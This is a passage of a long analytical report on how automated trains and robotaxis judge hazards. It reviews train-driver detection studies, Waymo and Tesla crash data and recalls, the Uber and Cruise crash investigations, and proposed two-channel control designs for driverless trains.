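In the first experiment, a system that found everyone scored 95 on average. The score fell to 66 when it missed someone who was hard to see and to 54 when it missed someone in plain view. The missed person's position mattered even more. When the missed person was hard to see, the system scored 36 if that person was in the train's path and less than 40 metres away, and 82 if they were outside its path and more than 80 metres away. The other two experiments produced similar gaps. In the second experiment, participants rated false alarms less harshly than misses overall, but for people and objects outside the train's path this difference appeared only at close range.

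Participants were right that a person on the track is in more danger than one beside it. They also forgave misses most easily when the person was far away, which is harder to defend. A train braking at 0.7 m/s² can stop within 40 metres only if it is travelling below 27 km/h, so on a main line a system has to detect people while they are still far away. The images may have encouraged this leniency, since most came from a shunting yard and the train was stationary in three quarters of the sequences. The participants were also not professional assessors. Still, the result is a reason to give assessors written criteria for which misses matter.

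### How soon drivers notice an object

European rail law allows a new system to be compared with the human driver, so German researchers have tried to measure how well drivers perform. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) describes 711 reactions recorded in the ATO-Sense project. In two simulators, 43 qualified drivers sounded the horn whenever they saw an orange or brown cube on or beside the track. The cubes had sides of 90 or 180 centimetres, roughly the heights of a child and an adult, and appeared about 800 metres ahead.

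Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating train drivers’ performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, analysed 690 reactions from these experiments. Average reaction times ranged from 1.14 seconds for a large orange cube at 160 km/h to 15.73 seconds for a small brown one at 40 km/h. Object size had the greatest effect. Low contrast made reactions 25 per cent slower. Drivers took more than twice as long to react at 40 km/h as at 100 km/h, perhaps because an object grows more slowly in their view when the train is slow. Dong, Fang and Jiang (2025), in *Railway safety under increasing speed*, also found faster responses at higher speeds, though drivers' attention narrowed towards the centre of the view.

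The slowest reactions were not the most dangerous. Starting from 800 metres away, a train at 40 km/h covers 175 metres during a 15.73-second reaction. That leaves 625 metres, and the train needs less than 100 to stop. At 160 km/h it needs about 1,400 metres, so even an instant reaction would be too late.

The fastest times also make drivers seem quicker to react than they would be in service. In one simulator, the large cube looked as big as a three-metre-tall object would at 800 metres. The other simulator showed the cubes at close to their true apparent size, and drivers at 100 km/h took about six seconds to react to a large orange cube. Every driver knew that cubes would appear, and most routes had several, whereas a driver in service may go years without meeting a serious obstacle. Tagiew and Balaji add that neither the project report nor the cleaned data gives the number of cubes that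 drivers missed, so calculating a miss rate would require the raw data or new experiments.

Above all, the experiments measured detection but not hazard evaluation. Cogan and colleagues told drivers to react to every cube without considering whether it was dangerous. The researchers expect responses to take longer in real driving.

Detection distances were much shorter in field tests than in the simulators. Tagiew and Balaji list German results published in 2003, in which drivers detected a person at a median distance of 240 metres by day and less than 60 metres at night. In Russian tests, the average distance was 323 metres for an adult-sized target and 186 metres for a child-sized one. In the simulator with realistic sizes, drivers at 100 km/h reacted to the large orange cube from more than 600 metres away. A bright cube that appears suddenly on an empty track is probably much easier to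 notice than a person who was already standing there.

### What the braking distance allows

A train travelling at 120 km/h, or 33.3 m/s, and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs this distance to stop:

d = v² / (2·b) = 33.3² / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 790 metres

The train takes about 48 seconds to stop, but this calculation leaves out the time the driver needs to react and the brakes need to take hold. For each object in the German tests, the same formula gives the highest speed from which a train can stop within the distance at which drivers detected it.

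| Object | Median detection distance | Highest speed for a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m | 85 km/h |
| Car, by day | 300 m | 74 km/h |
| Person, by day | 240 m | 66 km/h |
| Any of these at night | under 60 m | under 33 km/h |

Suppose a driver at 120 km/h sees a person on the track 240 metres ahead and brakes at once. The train reaches that point after 7.8 seconds, still travelling at 100 km/h. Without braking it would have arrived after 7.2 seconds, so braking gives the person about 0.6 more seconds to get away. The horn gives more than seven seconds' warning. At this range the most useful thing the driver can do is usually to make the person move, which works only if the person can hear the horn and is able and willing to leave. This may be why drivers think so much about what people can perceive and what they intend.

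Anticipation is valuable because the driver can act before the person is visible. A driver who knows that bathers cross near a lake can slow to 66 km/h beforehand and then stop for anyone seen at 240 metres. Each kilometre at that speed takes about 25 seconds longer than at 120 km/h. The delay is small at one lake in summer but large if the driver slows at every place where someone might appear.

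A machine could look farther ahead, and with a long-range camera it might detect a person at 790 metres. A train at 120 km/h takes 24 seconds to cover that distance without braking, long enough for somebody walking at 1.4 m/s to cover 33 metres. Almost anyone near the line could therefore be on it when the train arrives, though very few will be. Better sensors solve the problem of seeing people but not the harder problem of predicting what they will do. If someone steps off a platform without warning 200 metres ahead, no driver or machine can stop a train travelling at 120 km/h in time.

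### How many collisions drivers avoid

Railways record collisions fairly well but few of the occasions when a driver stopped in time, so the share of collisions that drivers avoid is hard to measure. Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024) estimated it indirectly in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, using data on 921 accidents in one European region, 611 of which had usable locations. They assumed that obstacles are equally common in all conditions and that drivers can never stop in time at night or in a curve. Under these assumptions, the accident rate at night and in curves equals the rate at which obstacles occur, and any lower rate on straight track in daylight must be due to drivers stopping in time.

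Straight track in daylight accounted for 41.55 per cent of running but only 33.72 per cent of accidents. This gives:

share avoided = 1 − (33.72 / 41.55) / (66.28 / 58.45) ≈ 0.28

Drivers therefore avoided about 28 per cent of collisions in good visibility, with a range of 16 to 40 per cent. The paper also reports that they avoided 12 per cent overall, a figure that Tagiew and Balaji repeat. This is 28.43 per cent multiplied by 41.55 per cent, or 11.81 per cent. The calculation is based on the assumption that every obstacle at night or in a curve results in a collision, so the 12 per cent partly reflects that assumption and does not measure how drivers perform in poor visibility.

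Small changes to the assumptions alter the results considerably. If drivers avoid a tenth of collisions at night and in curves, the same data imply that they avoid 36 per cent in good visibility and 21 per cent overall. It is plausible that they avoid some collisions in curves, because Lahneche and colleagues set the threshold for a curve at a radius of ten kilometres. Over 800 metres, such a bend departs from a straight line by only about eight metres, so a driver can often see along it. The estimates could also be too high, because wild animals were among the most common obstacles and many are active after dark. If obstacles of all kinds were 40 per cent more common at night and in curves, that alone would explain the difference in accident rates, and drivers might have avoided no collisions.

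Four of the six authors worked at Futurail, a company that develops driverless trains and would benefit from a low human benchmark. They acknowledge most of these weaknesses and note that late braking can make a collision less severe even when it does not prevent one.

Using mainly Danish safety reports, Rosić and colleagues found that more than 93 per cent of dangerous events with moving obstacles were avoided collisions. Denmark recorded over 1,200 risky events with people and at level crossings in 2019, compared with 199 accidents involving obstacles. This seems to contradict the figure from Lahneche and colleagues, but the two studies counted different events. The near misses in the Danish reports include people who got out of the way, by themselves or after hearing the horn, whereas Lahneche and colleagues tried to count only obstacles for which the train had to stop. A driverless train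 could therefore match the 12 per cent figure for human drivers and still kill more people, if it sounded the horn too late for them to move.

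## Cars on public roads: crash records, investigations and recalls

Automated cars on American roads produce crash and recall records of a kind that railways lack. Companies must report many crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, and they must file a recall report describing any safety defect they find. By August 2026, Waymo's cars alone had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Learning about hazard evaluation from these records requires knowing which parts of each car's driving system are learned and which are hand-written, but companies disclose this only in outline.

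### How five companies divide the work

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data. The slow part is a vision-language model for rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lane is clear. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path. Waymo trains these parts together, as in an end-to-end model, but the model also outputs objects and road features that other software can check. A separate "validation layer" then verifies the path.

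This layer is a runtime checker that uses more than hand-written rules. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes it as an AI-based system that checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning. The limits are presumably hand-written, while the judgement of whether a path breaks them may be partly learned. Waymo calls the layer independent, but in the 2025 description the decoder that generates the paths also generates signals for validating them, so one error could affect both.

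Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued against relying on a single end-to-end model in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He said Waymo had tried such systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. He added that even the largest models still hallucinate and that a car cannot undo a mistake. Neither the interview nor Waymo's post gives results from those trials, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the systems fell. Axios also points out that Waymo has an interest in the argument, because strict safety standards would favour the company that has spent more than 15 years testing.

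Tesla draws the opposite lesson. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the old modular software was easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Teslarati reports that his examples include deciding whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Elluswamy expects a model trained on human driving to learn the values behind such choices. Tesla also has a commercial reason to prefer this design. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that the hardware in a Waymo costs about ten times as much as in a comparable Tesla, whose only sensors are cameras.

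Understanding AI argues that people exaggerate the contrast between the two companies, because Waymo also builds large driving models. In its view, both companies think a trained network should generate the path, and they differ mainly over which sensors the network needs and what should check it.

Wayve, a British company, also describes its system as end-to-end. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the company could not simply add data and hope that hallucinations would disappear. He wants an architecture that is learned throughout but still functionally safe, with a safety case for its behaviour. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve's third-generation platform runs on Nvidia's vehicle computer and uses Nvidia's Halos safety system. "End-to-end" can therefore refer to the driving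 model without covering everything around it. Wayve wants to sell its software to many carmakers. In a funding announcement published by the investor OTPP, Kendall argued that autonomy would not spread through city-by-city robotaxi services alone.

Nvidia has described two systems that run in parallel in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end model does most of the driving, while a conventional system provides limits and a backup. Running both takes more computing power, and Nvidia sells the hardware that provides it. Mobileye, which sells driving chips and software to carmakers, argues for a "compound" system that combines several learned components with explicit safety rules, including its own RSS model.

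### What the crash rates show

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) is the most careful published comparison of Waymo with human drivers. It covers driverless miles through January 2025. The researchers, many of them Waymo employees, compared the company's crashes in the federal reports with human crash rates for the same kinds of vehicle, road and location.

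The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer such crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent) and 91 per cent fewer in which an airbag deployed (76 to 98 per cent). Even at the lower ends of these intervals, human drivers had about eight times as many of the injury crashes and four times as many of the airbag crashes. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

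Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reported later Waymo figures covering a longer distance, more than 170 million driverless miles through December 2025. Compared with an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes in each of three categories: airbag deployment, any injury and serious injury. These headline figures have no confidence intervals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, notes that the company has more recently put the reduction in serious crashes at 95 per cent.

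Ordinary errors in the human benchmark are unlikely to account for reductions this large. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because average American drivers would cause only about two deaths in 200 million miles. Crash rates also omit dangerous driving that happens not to end in a crash. If a robotaxi drives through a construction zone and hits nobody, its injury rate falls slightly, because it has covered more miles without an injury.

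No comparable figures exist for Tesla. The company publishes the distance its customers drive between collisions with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged, but those drivers supervise the system, prevent an unknown number of crashes, and choose when to use it. NHTSA investigators also wrote in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

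Tesla's driverless service is newer and much smaller. Tesla began a robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial service there with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). NHTSA estimates that about 1,000 Cybercabs exist. The document is about how Tesla certified the vehicle and contains no evidence of how well the software judges hazards.

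### Why a total cannot credit one part

If a learned planner proposes a path that would cause a crash once in 100,000 miles, and a checker stops 99 out of 100 of these paths, the car crashes once in ten million miles. A second car, whose planner proposes such a path once in a million miles and whose checker stops nine out of ten, crashes at the same rate. Removing the checker would multiply crashes by 100 in the first car and by ten in the second.

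Waymo's crash totals are not enough to distinguish between these two cars. The company would also have to publish how often its validation layer rejects a path and what would have happened if the car had taken it, which Waymo could estimate in simulation. Even then, lidar, detailed maps, remote staff or the choice of where the cars operate might explain part of the safety record. Comparing Waymo with Tesla doesn't isolate the effect of written rules either, because the companies differ in all of these respects.

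Individual failures can be more informative if investigators establish what the car detected, what it predicted and why it acted as it did. A broken traffic law alone doesn't show that a learned component was at fault, because the cause could equally be a hand-written priority, an outdated map or a person giving the car wrong advice.

### Uber in 2018: a person without a stable category

The most complete public account of such a failure is the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers.

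The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² can stop in less than 30 metres. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then alternated between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the category changed, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, and so lost the evidence that she was moving towards the car's lane. It treated any object in the "other" category with no history as stationary.

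Uber's software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because Uber's engineers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. To reduce unnecessary emergency braking, engineers had added a one-second delay during which the system withheld braking while it checked the danger or the human operator took over. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car began to slow only gradually. Braking at 7 m/s² without the delay would not have prevented the collision, but would have cut the speed from about 45 mph to under 20 mph.

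At least three of these faults involved decisions that engineers had written into the software: discarding the track, making no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and delaying braking. The unstable classification came from perception. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It also criticised Uber's weak safety management.

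Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the braking switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three. A simple separate system might have saved her, although the evidence comes from Volvo's own simulations.

The record does not show why the classifier kept changing its output. The bicycle, the bags hanging from it and the darkness may all have contributed. The record also cannot show whether a learned planner would have slowed down, because the car did not have one.

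### Cruise in 2023: the right response to a different crash

In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at roughly 7 mph, before stopping again.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and Exponent concluded that the software had misread the frontal collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is often sensible after a minor side impact, but it was dangerous with a woman under the car. Her legs remained visible to a side camera throughout, but the software stopped tracking them as part of a person. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have realised that something serious had happened and would not have driven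 on without checking.

The crash shows that an automated car still has to evaluate hazards after an impact. The car's response matched the hazard its software had inferred, so a better rule about when to pull over would have helped only if the car had also detected the person underneath it. A rule could avoid that problem by keeping the car still after any collision with a person until someone has checked. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay still in such a case.

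Investigators published the sequence of events but not the software, so the public cannot tell whether a trained model, written thresholds or a mixture of the two classified the collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information about the second movement. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

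### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this. In one incident, which NHTSA investigated, a car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near children who were getting off.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Its software had long included features to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After this change, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car out of the way.

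Each part may have been reasonable on its own. The old feature had not caused this behaviour until the prediction method changed, and the new method's output was harmful partly because of how the feature used it. Waymo fixed the problem by ensuring that the car no longer gave moving out of the way priority over staying still for a bus with its signals on. In Censi and colleagues' terms, this amounts to changing the order of two rules. It is unclear from the filing whether engineers had written that order explicitly or a model had learned it, and whether the new prediction method was a trained network.

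The first known case of a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus occurred on September 22, 2025. Waymo identified the cause in October and updated all affected cars between November 5 and November 17. It filed the recall on December 10, after reviewing, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the update sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

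In one later incident, on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

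The car initially responded correctly, but a worker then gave it a wrong answer. This failure also appears to differ from the one the recall had corrected. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report does not explain why the worker answered "No", how the car's software interpreted the flashing lights, or whether any rule could have kept the car stopped despite the answer.

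On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the 2025 update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

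Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). This does not contradict NHTSA, because most of the later incidents could have happened before March, and a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation.

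A majority of incidents after the update does not prove that it had no effect, either. Cars ran the faulty software widely for about two months, but almost a year passed between the update and the query. If the rate had fallen by 80 per cent, from ten incidents a month to two, there would have been 20 incidents before the update and about 23 after it. Growth in Waymo's fleet would also raise the later number. Two incidents a month might still be unacceptable, but judging the update requires the dates and causes of the incidents and the number of buses the cars encountered. NHTSA has kept the total count confidential.

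A separate crash in Santa Monica raises the question of how cautious automated cars should be near schools. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. NHTSA notes that it was drop-off time at a nearby elementary school and that other children and a crossing guard were in the area. Waymo says that the car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

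That comparison covers only the reaction after the child appeared. A careful driver might have slowed further beforehand, because parked cars outside a school at that hour often hide children. Hazard evaluation should likewise slow the car when danger is likely but not yet visible. Public records do not yet show whether 17 mph was too fast for the scene, or how the software had taken the school into account.

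### Waymo, flooded roads and closed lanes

In May 2026, Waymo reported a defect that more clearly involved the car's response to a hazard. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow but not stop after "detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". The sensors and classifier had thus detected the possible hazard, but the car did not respond strongly enough. The planner could have learned too weak a response, or engineers could have set a threshold too high. The description of the defect does not distinguish between these causes.

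Waymo's cars had more difficulty with closed freeway lanes. In Phoenix, they drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones once on April 11, 2026 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. These counts come from the company's June filing, as summarised in Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*.

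In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that a car might enter a construction zone because it wrongly prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway, because it did not recognise the zone, or for both reasons. Better scene understanding would help a car that doesn't recognise a row of cones as a closure. It might change nothing for a car that recognises the closure but enters it to avoid a merging vehicle, because that car has ranked one danger above another. The published description does not break down the 13 entries by cause.

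The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and on June 16 Waymo began updating the software to detect and avoid construction zones, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The problem returned, and Rivers reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Soon afterwards, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

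In a rolling roadblock, a police car moves slowly across several lanes to instruct drivers to stay behind it. The positions of the objects alone do not convey this instruction, and the police car could look like an obstacle with free space beside it. The software may have missed the instruction, or it may have recognised the police car but given too much priority to making progress. The published accounts do not establish which.

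California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide and filed a new recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the company described its recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety.

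At the end of November 2026, Waymo still had no final software remedy for the closed lanes. In the meantime, it relied on a written ban on freeway trips, which works even if the cars get no better at assessing construction zones. The ban also keeps the cars off the great majority of freeway stretches, where they would have met no closure. Cautious rules usually have this drawback, but it is less serious for a robotaxi company that can send its cars along other streets.

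A second recall, filed the same day, concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. Waymo had updated the software before filing. Three months earlier, the company had used an officer's hand signals as its example of a scene where vision-language models help, but had also warned that these models are too slow to control the car directly and are poor at spatial reasoning. Another part of the system therefore has to use the recognised gesture to decide to wait, and keep the car waiting. The two announcements do not show whether the recognition or the later decision failed.

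### Tesla's supervised software

A human driver is responsible for correcting Tesla's software, which further complicates NHTSA's investigations of the company. In October 2025, the agency opened an investigation of traffic violations that covers an estimated 2.9 million vehicles equipped with FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths. The table shows the main types of report. An incident may appear in more than one row because some complaints alleged more than one failure.

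| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Company crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop, or stay stopped, at a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or attempting to turn the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The agency had not verified every complaint. The six crash reports about red lights are stronger evidence that something went wrong. In at least some of those crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven into the intersection. This suggests that the car responded to the signal at first, which makes it less likely that it simply failed to see the light, though it could still have misread the light later.

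Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla took action to address the problem there. The repeated failures could have a local cause, such as a confusing arrangement of signals or an error in map data, or they could come from a general weakness in the model that this intersection happens to expose. NHTSA's opening document does not describe what Tesla changed, so readers cannot use it to tell which explanation is right.

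Elluswamy wants the car to learn trade-offs such as briefly entering an empty oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. The opposing-lane reports describe a similar manoeuvre, but they contain no evidence linking the incidents to a learned preference of this kind. Such a preference could in principle produce a dangerous lane change, but so could misread lane markings or a route error.

NHTSA is also examining whether drivers have enough warning to intervene. A driver can correct a slow drift towards the kerb more easily than a sudden start against a red light. When the software acts too quickly for the driver to respond, human supervision adds little safety. The agency sent Tesla a detailed request for records in December 2025. Tesla obtained an extension to February 23, 2026 for some of its answers and reported that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, according to an NHTSA extension record.

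In October 2024, NHTSA opened a second investigation, into crashes in sun glare and in dust or other airborne material. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. FSD relies only on cameras, and Tesla added a separate function to detect when visibility is too poor for them. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this function did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. In the additional crashes revealed by Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

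This is a failure to judge the limits of the car's perception. A planner could slow the car if it received a signal that its input was unreliable. Tesla began developing an improved version of the detection function in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not say in its closing summary whether the function uses written thresholds or a trained model, and the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the improved version or in which cars.

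In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It covers 3.2 million vehicles and is a required step before the agency can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). The upgrade is not a finding that the software is defective. NHTSA is studying six more recent incidents that may be related, along with the updated detection function and its warnings to drivers.

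On October 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's newer driverless cars, its Robotaxis, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reported incidents and no crashes, and notes that the petitioner supplied links to video footage. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is correct, the correction would depend on whether the car failed to detect the sign, failed to determine that the zone was active, or imitated human drivers who speed there.

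The public often knows even less about fatal crashes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash that killed a man. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged, but the details are redacted from the published record. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found similar redactions in November 2026. Readers cannot tell from the label "Autopilot or FSD" which of two quite different systems was running. They also cannot tell from "engaged" what the system commanded or whether the driver had overridden it, because the federal reporting rule also covers systems that were in use up to 30 seconds before a crash.

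## Driverless trains: control designs, safety cases and trials

Companies developing self-driving cars seldom disclose which of the cars' hazard judgements come from a trained model. Railway engineers must document this before an authority will approve a driverless train, so several detailed designs are public. Most of these designs use trained models to detect people and objects, and hand-written rules to decide whether to brake.

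### Why metros could do without scene understanding

A driverless metro has few hazards to evaluate because tunnels, fences and platform screen doors keep people off the track. Signalling keeps trains apart, and automatic train protection brakes any train that exceeds its speed limit or movement authority. None of this requires a computer to work out what a person intends. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska point out in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (2023) that driverless trains have run in such closed environments for decades because engineers there can neglect unexpected obstacles.

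Those obstacles return on open track. *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation*, by Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues, lists what a regional line adds: ageing infrastructure, a mix of freight and passenger trains, no physical barrier around the track, and frequent unprotected level crossings. Unless the railway closes off the line by fencing the whole route and replacing every crossing, a person or a system has to watch the track.

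Drivers also notice things that no camera would show. Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, mention the sound of a rail breaking and the violent movement of the suspension when a train takes points too fast. A driverless railway needs other ways to find these faults, such as maintenance trains that inspect the rails with ultrasound.

### Two channels, a voter and a kernel

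In 2022 Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska proposed a control design that they thought a regulator could approve for existing lines. They kept today's signalling, which issues each train's movement authority, and sought to automate the driver's lookout without letting a trained model control the brakes.

The design starts with two channels for each perception task: detecting obstacles, reading trackside signals, refining the train's position from landmarks, and watching passengers board. The channels have separate sensors, wiring and power supplies. One processes images with conventional software, in which engineers specify how to find features such as a pair of rails. The other uses a trained neural network.

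A program called a voter then compares the two results. If both channels report an obstacle but disagree about its distance, the voter passes on the shorter distance. If one channel keeps reporting an obstacle while the other keeps reporting a clear track, the voter declares a failure. The train then makes an emergency stop and switches to a degraded mode, in which it may continue more slowly.

The voter's result goes to the kernel, the central program that makes every braking decision. The kernel receives only three facts about obstacles: whether one is present, how far away it is, and whether the detector is working. It also calculates where the train would stop under ordinary and emergency braking. Suppose a train at 80 km/h needs about 350 metres to stop with its ordinary brakes and 225 metres with its emergency brakes. The train would use its ordinary brakes for an obstacle 400 metres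 ahead and its emergency brakes for one 300 metres ahead.

The kernel has no trained components. It is a state machine, a fixed list of states with exact conditions for moving between them, so engineers can check it with the methods they already use for signalling software. Only the perception channels need new methods. Haxthausen and colleagues would accept a network's correct answer in a test only if the network had based it on the right features. For example, it should recognise a child by size and face rather than by the doll the child is carrying.

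This design has learned perception but no learned evaluator. The kernel treats a track worker, a toddler and a fallen tree the same way if they are at the same distance. A person standing on a platform does not count as an obstacle because they are not on the track. The boarding monitor looks for people dangerously close to the train, but its purpose is to keep a stationary train from leaving, so an arriving train gets no warning that someone looks likely to step off the edge. In the formal model, the kernel controls traction, brakes and doors but has no output for the horn, which is often a driver's most useful tool.

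Engineers disagree about whether the conventional channel can detect obstacles well enough. In a February 2025 presentation, the safe.trAIn team assumed that only machine learning could detect obstacles in open surroundings. If they are right, the conventional channel will often miss things that the network finds. Disagreements between the two channels would mostly cause unnecessary stops, but safety would depend almost entirely on the network. There is a little evidence against this assumption. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests with a stationary Dutch train, grouping lidar points into objects without a trained network showed potential as an alternative detector.

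### Leaving surprises to people

After an emergency stop, a driver works out what has happened and moves the train slowly to a safe place. A driverless train needs a "disruption handler" to do this. Haxthausen and colleagues considered a broad one that would reason from general principles and priorities, because nobody can list every unforeseen event. They rejected it because proving that it would always reach a decision in time would be very hard, and checking that it had an adequate set of operating rules would take a tremendous effort. Those rules are extremely extensive and vary considerably between European countries. The difficulty of checking that a set of rules is adequate also limits road rulebooks.

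Their own handler covers only cases that engineers have specified completely. For example, if a train has run past the end of its movement authority, the handler requests a safe place to restart from the signalling centre. In all other cases, a remote operator takes over or a driver has to travel to the train. Engineers can add cases as they learn of them, but the remaining cases cause delays, which may be long if a train is stranded in the middle of a single-track line.

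The design is also limited to 120 km/h. Haxthausen and colleagues knew of no experimental evidence that obstacle detection works reliably above that speed, so they restricted their proposal to freight trains, metros and trams. Even 120 km/h is demanding, because a train at that speed needs about 790 metres to stop.

Some researchers would not approve a train that relied on a trained neural network alone for perception. Railways have far fewer images for training and testing than carmakers do, so estimates of how often the network fails are less trustworthy. If a conventional channel runs alongside the network, they argue, developers need only show that the network is free of systematic errors, which takes less data.

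### Six channels and one assumption

Haxthausen and Peleska, with Mario Gleirscher, later calculated how safe such a detector could be on a slow freight train. They assumed that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles. If the two channels in a module fail independently, both miss the same obstacle with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. They also assumed that a train meets an obstacle, or gets badly degraded images, twice a day. One module would then miss something about once in 7,500 hours. (The paper gives a rate about half as high, which does not follow from its own inputs, but the error does not affect the final result.)

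That is far too often, so the design combines three modules and brakes as soon as they disagree. The train fails to react only if all six channels miss the obstacle:

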